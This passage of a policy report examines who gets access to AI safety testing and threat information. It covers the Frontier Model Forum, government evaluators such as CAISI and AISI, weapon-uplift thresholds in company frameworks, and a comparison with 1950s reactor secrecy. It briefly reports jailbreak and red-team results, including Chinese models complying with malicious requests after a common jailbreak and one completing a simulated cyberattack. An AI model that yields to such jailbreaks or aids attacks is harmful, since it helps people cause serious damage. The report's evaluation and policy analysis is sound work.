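The risk of leaks is a better reason for a short list of recipients. Suppose every company receiving a dangerous finding has a 2 percent chance of leaking it within a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is about 11 percent with six recipients and about 45 percent with 30. But each company left out keeps running a model with a flaw it doesn't know about. Companies also need trust to share candidly, and the Frontier Model Forum warned in its May 2026 brief that they will hold back if they fear that sharing could bring a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage.

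Secrecy matters most in biology. A report that a model helped testers get past a particular obstacle in growing a virus tells an attacker which obstacle matters and which model to ask. Even a vague report can give someone the idea. Specialists call these dangers information hazards and attention hazards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts findings accordingly:

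| Who may know | What they may know |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The research question, general method, main results and limitations |
| Trusted networks | Detailed methods, and complete accounts of how an attack could unfold |
| The developer and a few others with a direct need, such as security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, private datasets and details of training data |

The trusted networks in this scheme include government agencies, researchers and "other AI model developers". The scheme does not require those developers to be Forum members, so hazard alone does not justify sharing only with members.

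### An arrangement that outsiders can apply to

Biosecurity researchers have already tried opening the middle tier to applicants. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported using AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar but the proteins might still work. Software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders missed many of the redesigned versions. The team helped suppliers patch the software before publishing, then gave the sensitive data and methods to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into levels by hazard. Researchers apply for what they need, and IBBIS checks who they are, where they work and how they intend to use it.

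Applicants to IBBIS do not need a frontier model or a six-figure fee, and the people judging their applications do not compete with them. Checking each applicant takes time, which is acceptable for a fixed body of data that will still matter next year but much less so for a jailbreak that attackers may already be using. The Forum could avoid this delay by vetting outside developers in advance, so that it could send all of them a warning on the day it received one.

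Groups linked to the Forum already share some biology test material on terms closer to those of IBBIS. The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that the founding members set up with philanthropists, supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, with photographs, about practical problems in virus research. The test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Forum's annual report, which mentions no membership requirement. The fund also paid for a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which was awaiting a hazard review when the report appeared.

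### What a non-member misses

A developer outside the Frontier Model Forum can read a great deal of its work. By September 2026 the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs, five of them mainly about biology, and technical reports on evaluation and other subjects. In July, for instance, the Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that an AI agent combined with specialised biology software may have abilities that testers would not find by examining either one alone. A small developer can act on that by testing the two together.

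Later in 2026 the Forum released a method for rating how serious a cyber jailbreak is. It scores how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to find. An agreed scale could have helped in June, when officials acted against Anthropic's models over a reported jailbreak. Anyone can use the method and, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, send comments until 21 December. The Forum will consider the comments in consultation with its members.

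Outsiders mainly lack the details of threats and early notice of them. When one member finds a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models, the other members can test their own safeguards at once, while outsiders may have to wait. The Forum's guidance on biology suggests that details of a weakness can go to more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. Newcomers to the Forum must also outperform models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so an outside developer that waited that long for a warning might receive it after replacing the vulnerable model.

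Missing this information is probably a moderate loss for most small developers. A company whose safeguards still fail against well-known attacks would gain more from fixing those weaknesses than from learning about secret attacks. Open-weight developers would benefit less from warnings about jailbreaks, since their users can remove the safeguards. The loss is largest for a company with a strong closed model, decent safeguards and few staff to look for ways around them.

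In February the Forum announced that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it said it was still working on this, and in September its list of news and publications included no mention of an outside company that had joined.

### What governments pass on

Forum membership does not seem to give developers direct access to government secrets. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Meserole described the existing channels to agencies such as CAISI as bilateral, with each developer having its own. Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but have no known CAISI agreement, while xAI has an agreement but is not a member. After running its 2025 workshops with the Forum, VCDNP recommended that developers and nuclear security specialists set up continuing channels of communication, which suggests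 that even Forum members did not have good ones.

Forum members could still benefit indirectly from government testing. The sharing agreement covers weaknesses like those AISI found in OpenAI's biological safeguards, so OpenAI could in principle have told Meta about any that might affect Meta's models, while a non-member such as Arcee would not have been told. It is not known whether this has happened, and the terms of government testing may forbid it. If it does happen, a public agency's findings would reach some companies it never tested but not others, and the members would decide which. The agencies could prevent this by warning every developer with an affected model about weaknesses that many models have in common.

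Stan (2026), relaying a report by The Information, writes that three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. Li (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the planners had not decided who could join. They did not expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers at first, though those companies could come under the body's standards once their models were capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that open-source developers would then have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

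## Who writes the tests and the thresholds

Any new standards body for frontier AI would start from the safety frameworks that large developers have already written for themselves. A safety framework is a company's public policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic's framework sets how strong the company's safeguards must be for each capability threshold.

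Similar thresholds have since appeared in US government guidance, a California law and an EU code. If officials took them from the companies, those companies helped write rules that their competitors may have to meet.

### One threshold in nine documents

The easiest threshold to trace is the point at which a model gives a person without expert training enough help to make a weapon. The table lists nine versions of it by date. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons unless otherwise noted.

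| Document | Who gets the help | What the model does | Who draws the exact line |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Not specified | Lowers barriers to biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Non-experts | Substantially lowers the barrier to designing, making, acquiring or using weapons | Nobody |
| OpenAI framework, December 2023 | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | Gives meaningfully better help in creating a threat | OpenAI |
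| Google DeepMind framework, May 2024 | Non-experts | Significantly helps to develop known biological threats | Google DeepMind |
| NIST draft, July 2024 | Each type of attacker the developer identifies | Makes an attack cheaper, larger or open to more people | The developer |
| NIST draft, January 2025 | Less sophisticated attackers in particular | Reduces existing barriers to chemical and biological weapons | The developer |
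| Anthropic framework, May 2025 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly helps to make or obtain weapons and deploy them | Anthropic |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Malicious actors | Significantly lowers barriers to weapons or increases their impact | The developer, under EU supervision |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Anyone | Gives expert-level help that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The developer |

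The shared wording comes from commitments made to the White House, not from any one company's framework. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to test whether their models lowered "barriers to entry" for weapons. President Biden's order used nearly the same phrase three months later, and the EU code repeated it in 2025. Officials and companies negotiated the commitments, so outsiders cannot tell who suggested the phrase.

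The companies' influence is clearer in the idea that each developer should write and publish its own thresholds. California made this a legal duty for the largest developers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. That seems right for California. It fits the EU Act less well, because negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, when Anthropic's framework was three months old and OpenAI's was only just appearing. The later EU code is closer to the company frameworks, because it asks developers to define levels of risk by what their models can do.

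### What NIST took from the companies

NIST, which houses CAISI, wrote its guidance on misuse as voluntary advice under Biden's order. The first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), advised developers to list the likely attackers and their methods, then define a risk threshold for each. As examples of such lists, it cited the frameworks of three large developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one small start-up, Magic, which builds AI for programming.

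NIST changed this step in the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which advised developers to match each expected ability to suitable protections and to consider the risk in light of "organizational risk tolerances". This is closer to Anthropic's pairing of thresholds with safeguards, and it is easier to satisfy because a developer no longer has to state what level of risk it would not accept.

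Company methods are most visible in the second draft's appendix on chemical and biological weapons. NIST suggested examining a model's abilities at each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and cited a method OpenAI had published. It also advised giving models the software that human experts use, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 had done better on DNA and protein tasks with such tools in the joint American and British tests. But NIST also drew on RAND, the Department of Homeland Security and academic work, and it cited a critique of OpenAI's weapons tests.

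Government may also have influenced industry. In 2025, NIST suggested publishing the general framework and broad types of attacker but sharing detailed scenarios and routes to harm only with a limited group. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers for biological tests, from the same year, divide information in much the same way. Both bodies were consulting many of the same specialists, so we can't tell from the resemblance who borrowed from whom.

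NIST wrote no appendix on nuclear weapons. Secrecy makes it hard for companies to design nuclear security tests and, as the Frontier Model Forum found, to set meaningful thresholds. OpenAI moved nuclear risks into a category for further research when it revised its framework in April 2025. Thresholds for nuclear material are much simpler, because inspectors can weigh it. A store with at least two kilograms of fresh plutonium falls into the international category that needs the strictest protection.

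Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI five days after NIST released the second draft of its guidance, and no final version is publicly known. The guidance is therefore not binding, but it remains the fullest public account of what American officials thought a developer should do.

### How companies reach the people who write the rules

The best evidence on how AI companies influence policy is an interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others. None of the experts was working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers counted how many interviews identified each route as important:

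| Route of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, including which risks and measures officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding academic research and providing its computing power | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
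| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

The counts measure how often experts thought of a route rather than how well it works, and the sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. Most feared that industry would bring about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars.

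Safety frameworks are a form of agenda-setting. Some of the experts worried that Anthropic's framework and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that it avoids new spending while its competitors have to catch up. This motive fits thresholds especially well.

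Developers also influence the tests by supplying the models. A government tester with access only to Claude and GPT learns to measure what those models do and how their makers run them. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher who said that evaluators must stay on companies' "good side", told Axios that short testing periods and limited access also result from this dependence on voluntary cooperation. He was talking about private evaluators, but CAISI cannot require developers to provide models either.

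Staff who move between companies and government bring their methods with them. According to Wei and colleagues, companies pay for some government posts that have no public funding, and hire officials who have worked on AI rules. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Officials also move to small companies. Cédric O, a former senior French official, helped found the start-up Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU AI Act that would have covered it. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered.

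Outsiders can most easily take part by commenting on drafts. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI, reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The second draft was more useful to open-weight developers than the first. But officials choose the framework before they receive comments, and one European expert in the interview study thought the stage before a draft exists was potentially the most important.

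NIST's AI consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including the large developers, universities, small firms and non-profits. Its size makes it hard for any single company to dominate, but companies that train frontier models can offer evidence that the other members do not have.

Developers have more control when they pay for the tests themselves. Several recent proposals would have states or the federal government license private verifiers to certify AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. It proposes requiring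 developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. Insurance could work well for common accidents, but insurers have almost no past cases from which to price an engineered epidemic.

Customers can also shape how an evaluator builds a test. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked for a harder version of a hacking benchmark, using serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly would mean buying the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for a test with 20. One frontier developer suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would cost the developer less but be more dangerous for everyone else.

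### Sacks and Anthropic

The public argument over capture intensified in October 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, arguing that people should be somewhat afraid of AI.

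Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, and that SB 53, the California bill it had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

The record on start-ups mostly supports Anthropic. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Smaller companies with models that large have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious incidents. Most start-ups train nothing near that size. As an illustration, a framework and tests costing $5 million a year would take 1 percent of revenue from a company at the cutoff and 25 percent from one with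 $20 million, which is a good reason to have a cutoff.

Anthropic had suggested a lower limit in its July 2025 proposal for a transparency law, which mentioned revenue of around $100 million or yearly spending of $1 billion on research and equipment. That proposal would have covered a company with $200 million in revenue, but California exempts such a company from its main duties.

Sacks's charge is stronger when applied to who writes the standards. Anthropic already had a framework when California required one, so complying required little extra work. It has also said openly that its goal has been to offer an example for other companies' policies (Anthropic, 2026), and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. Setting a public example is a legitimate way to influence policy, and rivals can argue against it, but the company still gains an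 advantage if legislators adopt its example.

Anthropic's concern about the danger appears sincere, though critics accuse it of fear-mongering for profit. In May 2025 the company applied its stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, which cost money and annoyed some legitimate users. A sincere concern can also be profitable, as in Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. But Wei and colleagues point out that accusations of regulatory capture can serve the accuser's interests too, and investors in AI start-ups gain from lighter rules.

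### Lax, strict or familiar

Companies that write their own thresholds can also loosen them. Anthropic's log lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. By April 2026, Anthropic said that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it.

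Other changes went the opposite way. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of investors, power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers. OpenAI, like Anthropic, applied its strong biological safeguards as a precaution. It did so for ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, before it had firm evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The companies have therefore accepted some burdens under their own thresholds, though they decided when to do so.

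None of the nine documents puts a number on how much help counts as "significant" or "substantial". NIST advises that uplift studies have enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, but the developer decides which effects are worrying. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a laboratory task without a model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to a rate p, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 7.84 × [0.05 × 0.95 + p(1 − p)] / (p − 0.05)² people in each group.

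A developer that worries only about a rise to 25 percent needs about 46 people in each group, while one that worries about a rise to 10 percent needs about 430. At the $1,600 per participant assumed earlier for Active Site's trial, the participants' time would cost about $150,000 in the first case and $1.4 million in the second. A company can thus make its threshold much cheaper to test without changing the wording of its framework, but the smaller trial is much more likely to miss a dangerous effect.

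The evidence suggests that the accepted thresholds are better described as familiar to the companies that wrote them than as lax or strict. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have the tests, staff and paperwork, and officials have learned what a good framework looks like largely by reading theirs. Lax thresholds would let a small developer comply cheaply while the public bore the risk. If the thresholds were strict, it would face costs that its larger rivals can spread over far more revenue, though it might also be safer.

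Familiarity is a smaller barrier than a licence or a secret test, because the frameworks are public and a newcomer can copy them. Magic, for example, had its own policy by 2024. NIST recommends that developers with limited resources save on trials by comparing their model with a well-studied one, but this works only while the large developers and their testers keep publishing results.

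## Classified reactor data and the nuclear industry of the 1950s

The fear that government secrets will give a few companies a lasting lead predates AI. After the Second World War, the US government kept most reactor technology secret, and the law barred private companies from owning reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran both the weapons programme and reactor research until 1975, decided which companies could see the secret technology. Congress later tried to stop those companies from turning early access into a monopoly. The reactor market settled decades ago, so the results are known.

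### The first four teams

Reactor designs and test results were Restricted Data, so an electricity company could not work out whether atomic power would ever pay. In 1951 the Commission invited companies to study its reactor work, and four teams responded:

- Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison
- Commonwealth Edison and the Public Service Company of Northern Illinois
- Pacific Gas and Electric and the construction firm Bechtel
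- Monsanto Chemical and Union Electric of Missouri

*Atomic Development by Industry*, a 1951 news report from the American Institute of Physics, gives the general terms. Each team would survey the Commission's reactor projects and judge whether it could design, build and run a reactor that produced both electricity and fissionable material. It would then report to the Commission on what research was still needed and what part industry should play.

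The Commission put off further proposals because its technical staff, laboratories and contractors were already heavily committed. CAISI's shortage of testers similarly limits its number of partners. But the Commission already knew the companies it started with. An earlier report in Time magazine listed Dow and Monsanto among its contractors, though General Electric and Carbide & Carbon Chemicals held almost half the value of its contracts with major companies.

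In 1952 Dow and Detroit Edison offered to spend $250,000, about $3 million in today's money, on further studies and some development work. The Atomic Energy Commission accepted, according to Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* (1952).

None of the four teams became a major reactor maker. Commonwealth Edison instead bought its Dresden power station from General Electric.

The study teams learned enough to judge a reactor, but General Electric and Westinghouse learned how to make one because the government was paying them to design and run reactors. General Electric operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford and the Knolls laboratory, which worked on submarine reactors. Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory, where it developed the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. It then supplied the reactor for the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957.

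### Access by application

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence. The U.S. Congress said in the act's opening declaration that the development of atomic energy should "strengthen free competition in private enterprise". Section 141 required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the spread of technical information as far as security allowed.

The Commission then created access permits. A company could apply for one if it needed secret data on the civil uses of atomic energy for its business. Its employees still had to pass the security investigations that section 145 required, and the permits did not cover weapon design. But a company no longer needed a government contract or an invitation to join a study team to see the data.

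The access permits of the 1950s were more open to newcomers than the industrial security rules that AI developers face today, which require a government body or cleared contractor to sponsor a firm. Access permits still exist in the Energy Department's regulations, but they remain limited to civil uses, so they would not help a developer check whether its model had answered a question about bomb design correctly.

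### The compulsory licences

Patents were also a worry, because the government had paid for most reactor research, yet a contractor could patent what it learned and then charge its rivals or shut them out. Section 152 partly addressed this by giving the government ownership of inventions made under its contracts, unless the Commission waived that right. The Commission licensed its patents to American companies for free. By 1964 it held about 3,300 patents and had issued more than 1,000 licences, mostly to small firms.

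Section 153 covered patents that companies owned themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a company that held or had applied for a Commission licence to work with nuclear materials or reactors could also ask for a licence to use someone else's patent. The Commission had to hold a hearing within 60 days and could grant the request only if it found that:

- the invention was of primary importance to producing or using atomic energy
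- the licence was of primary importance to the applicant's work
- that work was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act
- the owner would not license the patent on reasonable terms

The owner would receive a reasonable royalty, and under section 154 no court could order the new user to stop.

President Eisenhower had proposed compulsory licensing "for a limited period", hoping that enough companies would enter the field within five years. The rule first covered patents applied for before September 1959. Congress extended it in 1959, 1964, 1969 and 1974, so it finally covered applications filed before September 1979. Patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so some remained subject to the rule into the 1990s.

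The Commission appears never to have forced an owner to license a patent under section 153. Its officials testified in 1959 and 1964 that they had never used the power. The hearings appear in *Incentives & Awards*, part of a 1976 patent study by the Energy Research and Development Administration, the Commission's successor. Officials argued that the rule's "very existence" might discourage abuses. That is possible, but the lack of use doesn't show whether the rule deterred abuses or was never needed. The Commission's patent lawyer, Roland Anderson, knew of no company that had refused a licence, but said the Commission did not necessarily know what companies did among themselves.

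The study reprints two applications for compulsory licences, neither of which concerned a power reactor. Hewlett-Packard wanted to use a patented detector for chemical analysis. Picker Corporation applied in 1969 over a medical camera that Hal Anger had invented at the University of California. By Picker's account, the government at first held broad rights to the invention and could have licensed it to other companies. In 1962 officials agreed that the broad rights had been a mistake and accepted narrower ones. Anger then licensed the camera exclusively to Picker's competitor Nuclear-Chicago, and both sued Picker for infringement. If Picker's account is right, it needed a compulsory licence only because the government had given up its broader rights.

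Even a rule that the Commission used often would have left contractors with much of their advantage. At the 1964 hearing, Anderson agreed that a company with a government contract could get ahead of a rival without one because it had "advance knowledge". Engineers who spend years learning which materials crack and which pumps fail take that knowledge to their next job. A competitor with a permit and a licence could read the reports and copy the patented part, but it would still have to learn the rest for itself.

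### Who won the market

In 1964 Commissioner James Ramey told Congress that of the seven equipment companies, "only about two companies are really doing real well". Four years later the consultancy Arthur D. Little examined the industry for the Commission and the Justice Department in *Competition in nuclear power supply industry*. In 1969 the Commission's general counsel, Joseph Hennessey, cited the report as evidence that competition was growing in some parts of the industry but remained very narrow in others.

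Arthur D. Little had found that companies in the heavy electrical industry licensed patents to one another cheaply. The Commission pointed out that this did not show what happened to a company with no patents to offer in exchange.

By 1981 four companies supplied the American light-water reactors that were under construction or on order, according to *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The same four had made every commercial reactor operating in the United States in 2010:

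| Supplier | Reactors operating in 2010 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 48 | 46% |
| General Electric | 35 | 34% |
| Combustion Engineering | 14 | 13% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 7 | 7% |

These figures leave out cancelled orders and plants that had already closed, so they are only a rough guide to sales at the time. But despite the access permits and the patent rule, the two companies that had run the Commission's naval reactor laboratories supplied four fifths of the fleet.

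### Cowan's lock-in argument

The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light-water reactors came to dominate although people considered them inferior to other technologies. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going, while other designs use gas or "heavy" water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. The US Navy had adopted light water early for submarines and developed it heavily, so it had a large head start when a civilian market appeared and was entrenched by the time the other designs were ready.

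The argument depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose that the cost of a plant falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles. The first light-water plant costs 100, and the first plant of a better design would cost 90. If companies have already built eight light-water plants, the eighth costs about 73. The better design would not match that until its fourth plant, so its first three buyers would have to pay extra. If no one is willing to do so, companies will keep building the worse design.

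*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* describes how reactors that had seemed cheap in the mid-1960s became much more expensive over the next decade. That weakens the simplest version of the argument, that experience lowers prices. But experience can still help by reducing risk, because a utility would rather buy a design that others have already run and regulators have already examined.

*Pressuring light water*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, supports Cowan's view that light water was not an obvious choice, noting that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

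Lock-in explains which reactor designs succeeded better than it explains which companies did. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also sold light-water reactors, so the Navy's choice of design cannot by itself explain why Westinghouse outsold both. General Electric's first submarine reactor, for the *Seawolf*, was cooled by liquid sodium, and the Navy later replaced it with a water-cooled one. General Electric still became the second-largest supplier, with a different kind of light-water reactor from Westinghouse's.

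### Customers, size and cheap sales

General Electric and Westinghouse had been selling generators and turbines to utilities since the nineteenth century. A utility could buy its first reactor from a supplier it already knew, which was also large enough to pay for repairs if something went wrong. Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox had sold boilers to the same customers. Both had also worked on ship reactors, so it is hard to separate the effect of government work on reactor sales from the effect of existing customer relationships.

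Price probably mattered most in the 1960s. At the start of that decade, industry and government generally agreed that nuclear power would not compete with coal and oil until the 1970s. Between 1963 and 1966, General Electric and Westinghouse promoted it anyway by selling complete plants at a fixed price under turnkey contracts. If a plant cost more than estimated, the manufacturer paid the difference. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) credits these contracts with making the two companies the industry's leaders and reports significant losses on 14 plants. A smaller firm with an equally good reactor could not have absorbed such losses.

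The government also supported the industry in ways that did not favour particular firms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made every manufacturer's reactors easier to sell by limiting what operators and suppliers would have to pay after an accident and promising $500 million of government money on top of private insurance. The Department of Energy estimates that, through 2005, this subsidy was worth at least as much as everything the Commission spent on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

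The government's contracts therefore seem to have been necessary for the two companies' success, but not sufficient. The companies learned to build reactors through the contracts, and their existing customers and ample capital let them sell what they had learned before anyone else could catch up.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

Safety testing should give a company a much smaller head start than a naval reactor contract did. A reactor contractor learned to make the product it would later sell, while safety testing mainly helps a developer learn which outputs to prevent. NNSA's list of warning signs helped Anthropic recognise conversations about nuclear weapons, but it did not make Claude better at writing software or answering customers' questions. Today's laboratory partnerships are a closer match to those contracts, because scientists' corrections could improve the models.

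The Commission's patent policy would work fairly well for NNSA's list of warning signs. The government owned the inventions it had paid for, so it could license them to everyone at no cost to the original contractor. NNSA could share its list in the same way, but it would have to check who received it.

Access permits would work less well for AI testing. Much of the secret reactor data had ordinary commercial uses, and by 1976 the government had declassified atomic energy information in all but a few fields, but the facts a tester needs to judge an answer about bomb design will stay secret. Permits also gave companies documents to read, which took little of officials' time once the companies had their clearances. Red-teaming requires specialists, and a right to apply for it would not create more of them.

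The fixed-price reactors resemble the chatbots that large developers sold to federal agencies for a dollar or less, but the utilities were much more committed to their purchases. A utility that bought a light-water reactor expected to run it for decades and could not exchange it for a gas-cooled one. An agency that has written its software around one company's model faces some switching costs, but the Pentagon gave itself only 180 days to remove Claude.

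## What developers outside the partnerships can obtain

AI developers outside the testing partnerships have more options than the reactor companies of the 1950s, which could learn little without the Atomic Energy Commission's permission. A few have had a government test their models without asking for it.

### Tests that need no agreement

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI can test one whether or not the developer cooperates. It usually copies the weights from Hugging Face, runs the model on cloud servers under its own control, and checks its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. Its main reports so far are these:

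| Model | Published | Main comparison models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more hacking and software tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40 percent on one hacking benchmark, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the best American models |
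| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (with Britain's AISI) | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the strongest American models | Completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 for the American models |

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, used 19 benchmarks and was harsh on DeepSeek. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak, while the American models answered 8 percent. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates".

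CAISI has published results that American companies would not have chosen, as well as some that sound like advertising for them. The 2025 report found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than a comparable DeepSeek model. By May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion.

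DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the American leaders. CAISI estimated eight months, partly because it used tests that developers had not seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

CAISI combines the benchmarks by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model's chance of solving a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

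None of the five reports measured whether a model could help with a biological or nuclear weapon. Several included general science questions, some about biology, but a model can pass a graduate exam without being much use to an attacker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came closest. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but the benchmark scored only compliance and detail, so a wrong answer could score as well as a correct one. Biosecurity is part of CAISI's remit, so it may have tested the models for biological risk and kept the results inside the government.

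The Kimi K3 test covered only hacking. Moonshot offered the model online from 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. This was the only one of the five reports published while the developer could still decide not to release the weights.

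Both July reports came out despite the reported order to pause publication, but CAISI's reports on Chinese models have become narrower. CAISI (2025) measured how often Kimi K2 Thinking repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English). The 2026 reports contain no such measurement. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, and to justify the reported decision to block it from publishing assessments.

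A Chinese developer whose model leads the open-weight field gets a free and fairly thorough public test of the model's hacking ability. American open-weight developers get no equivalent test, because CAISI's public reports use American models mainly for comparison.

### A company of 40 people

Suppose that an American company with 40 employees has trained an open-weight model. Before publishing it, the company wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon. To get everything that Anthropic got, it would have to go through six steps:

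| Step | Time and cost | What could stop the company |
|---|---|---|
| Run public benchmarks | Probably days, and hundreds or thousands of dollars | Nothing for hacking, little for biology, but it cannot grade nuclear answers |
| Hire an evaluator | From a week to several months, at a negotiated price | Money |
| Ask CAISI or AISI for a test | No fee and no published timetable | Neither has to say yes |
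| Find a sponsor for a facility clearance | Usually months | No classified contract that requires it |
| Get staff cleared | Usually months | No facility clearance |
| Run the model on a classified computer | Depends on the host | No agency that wants it there |

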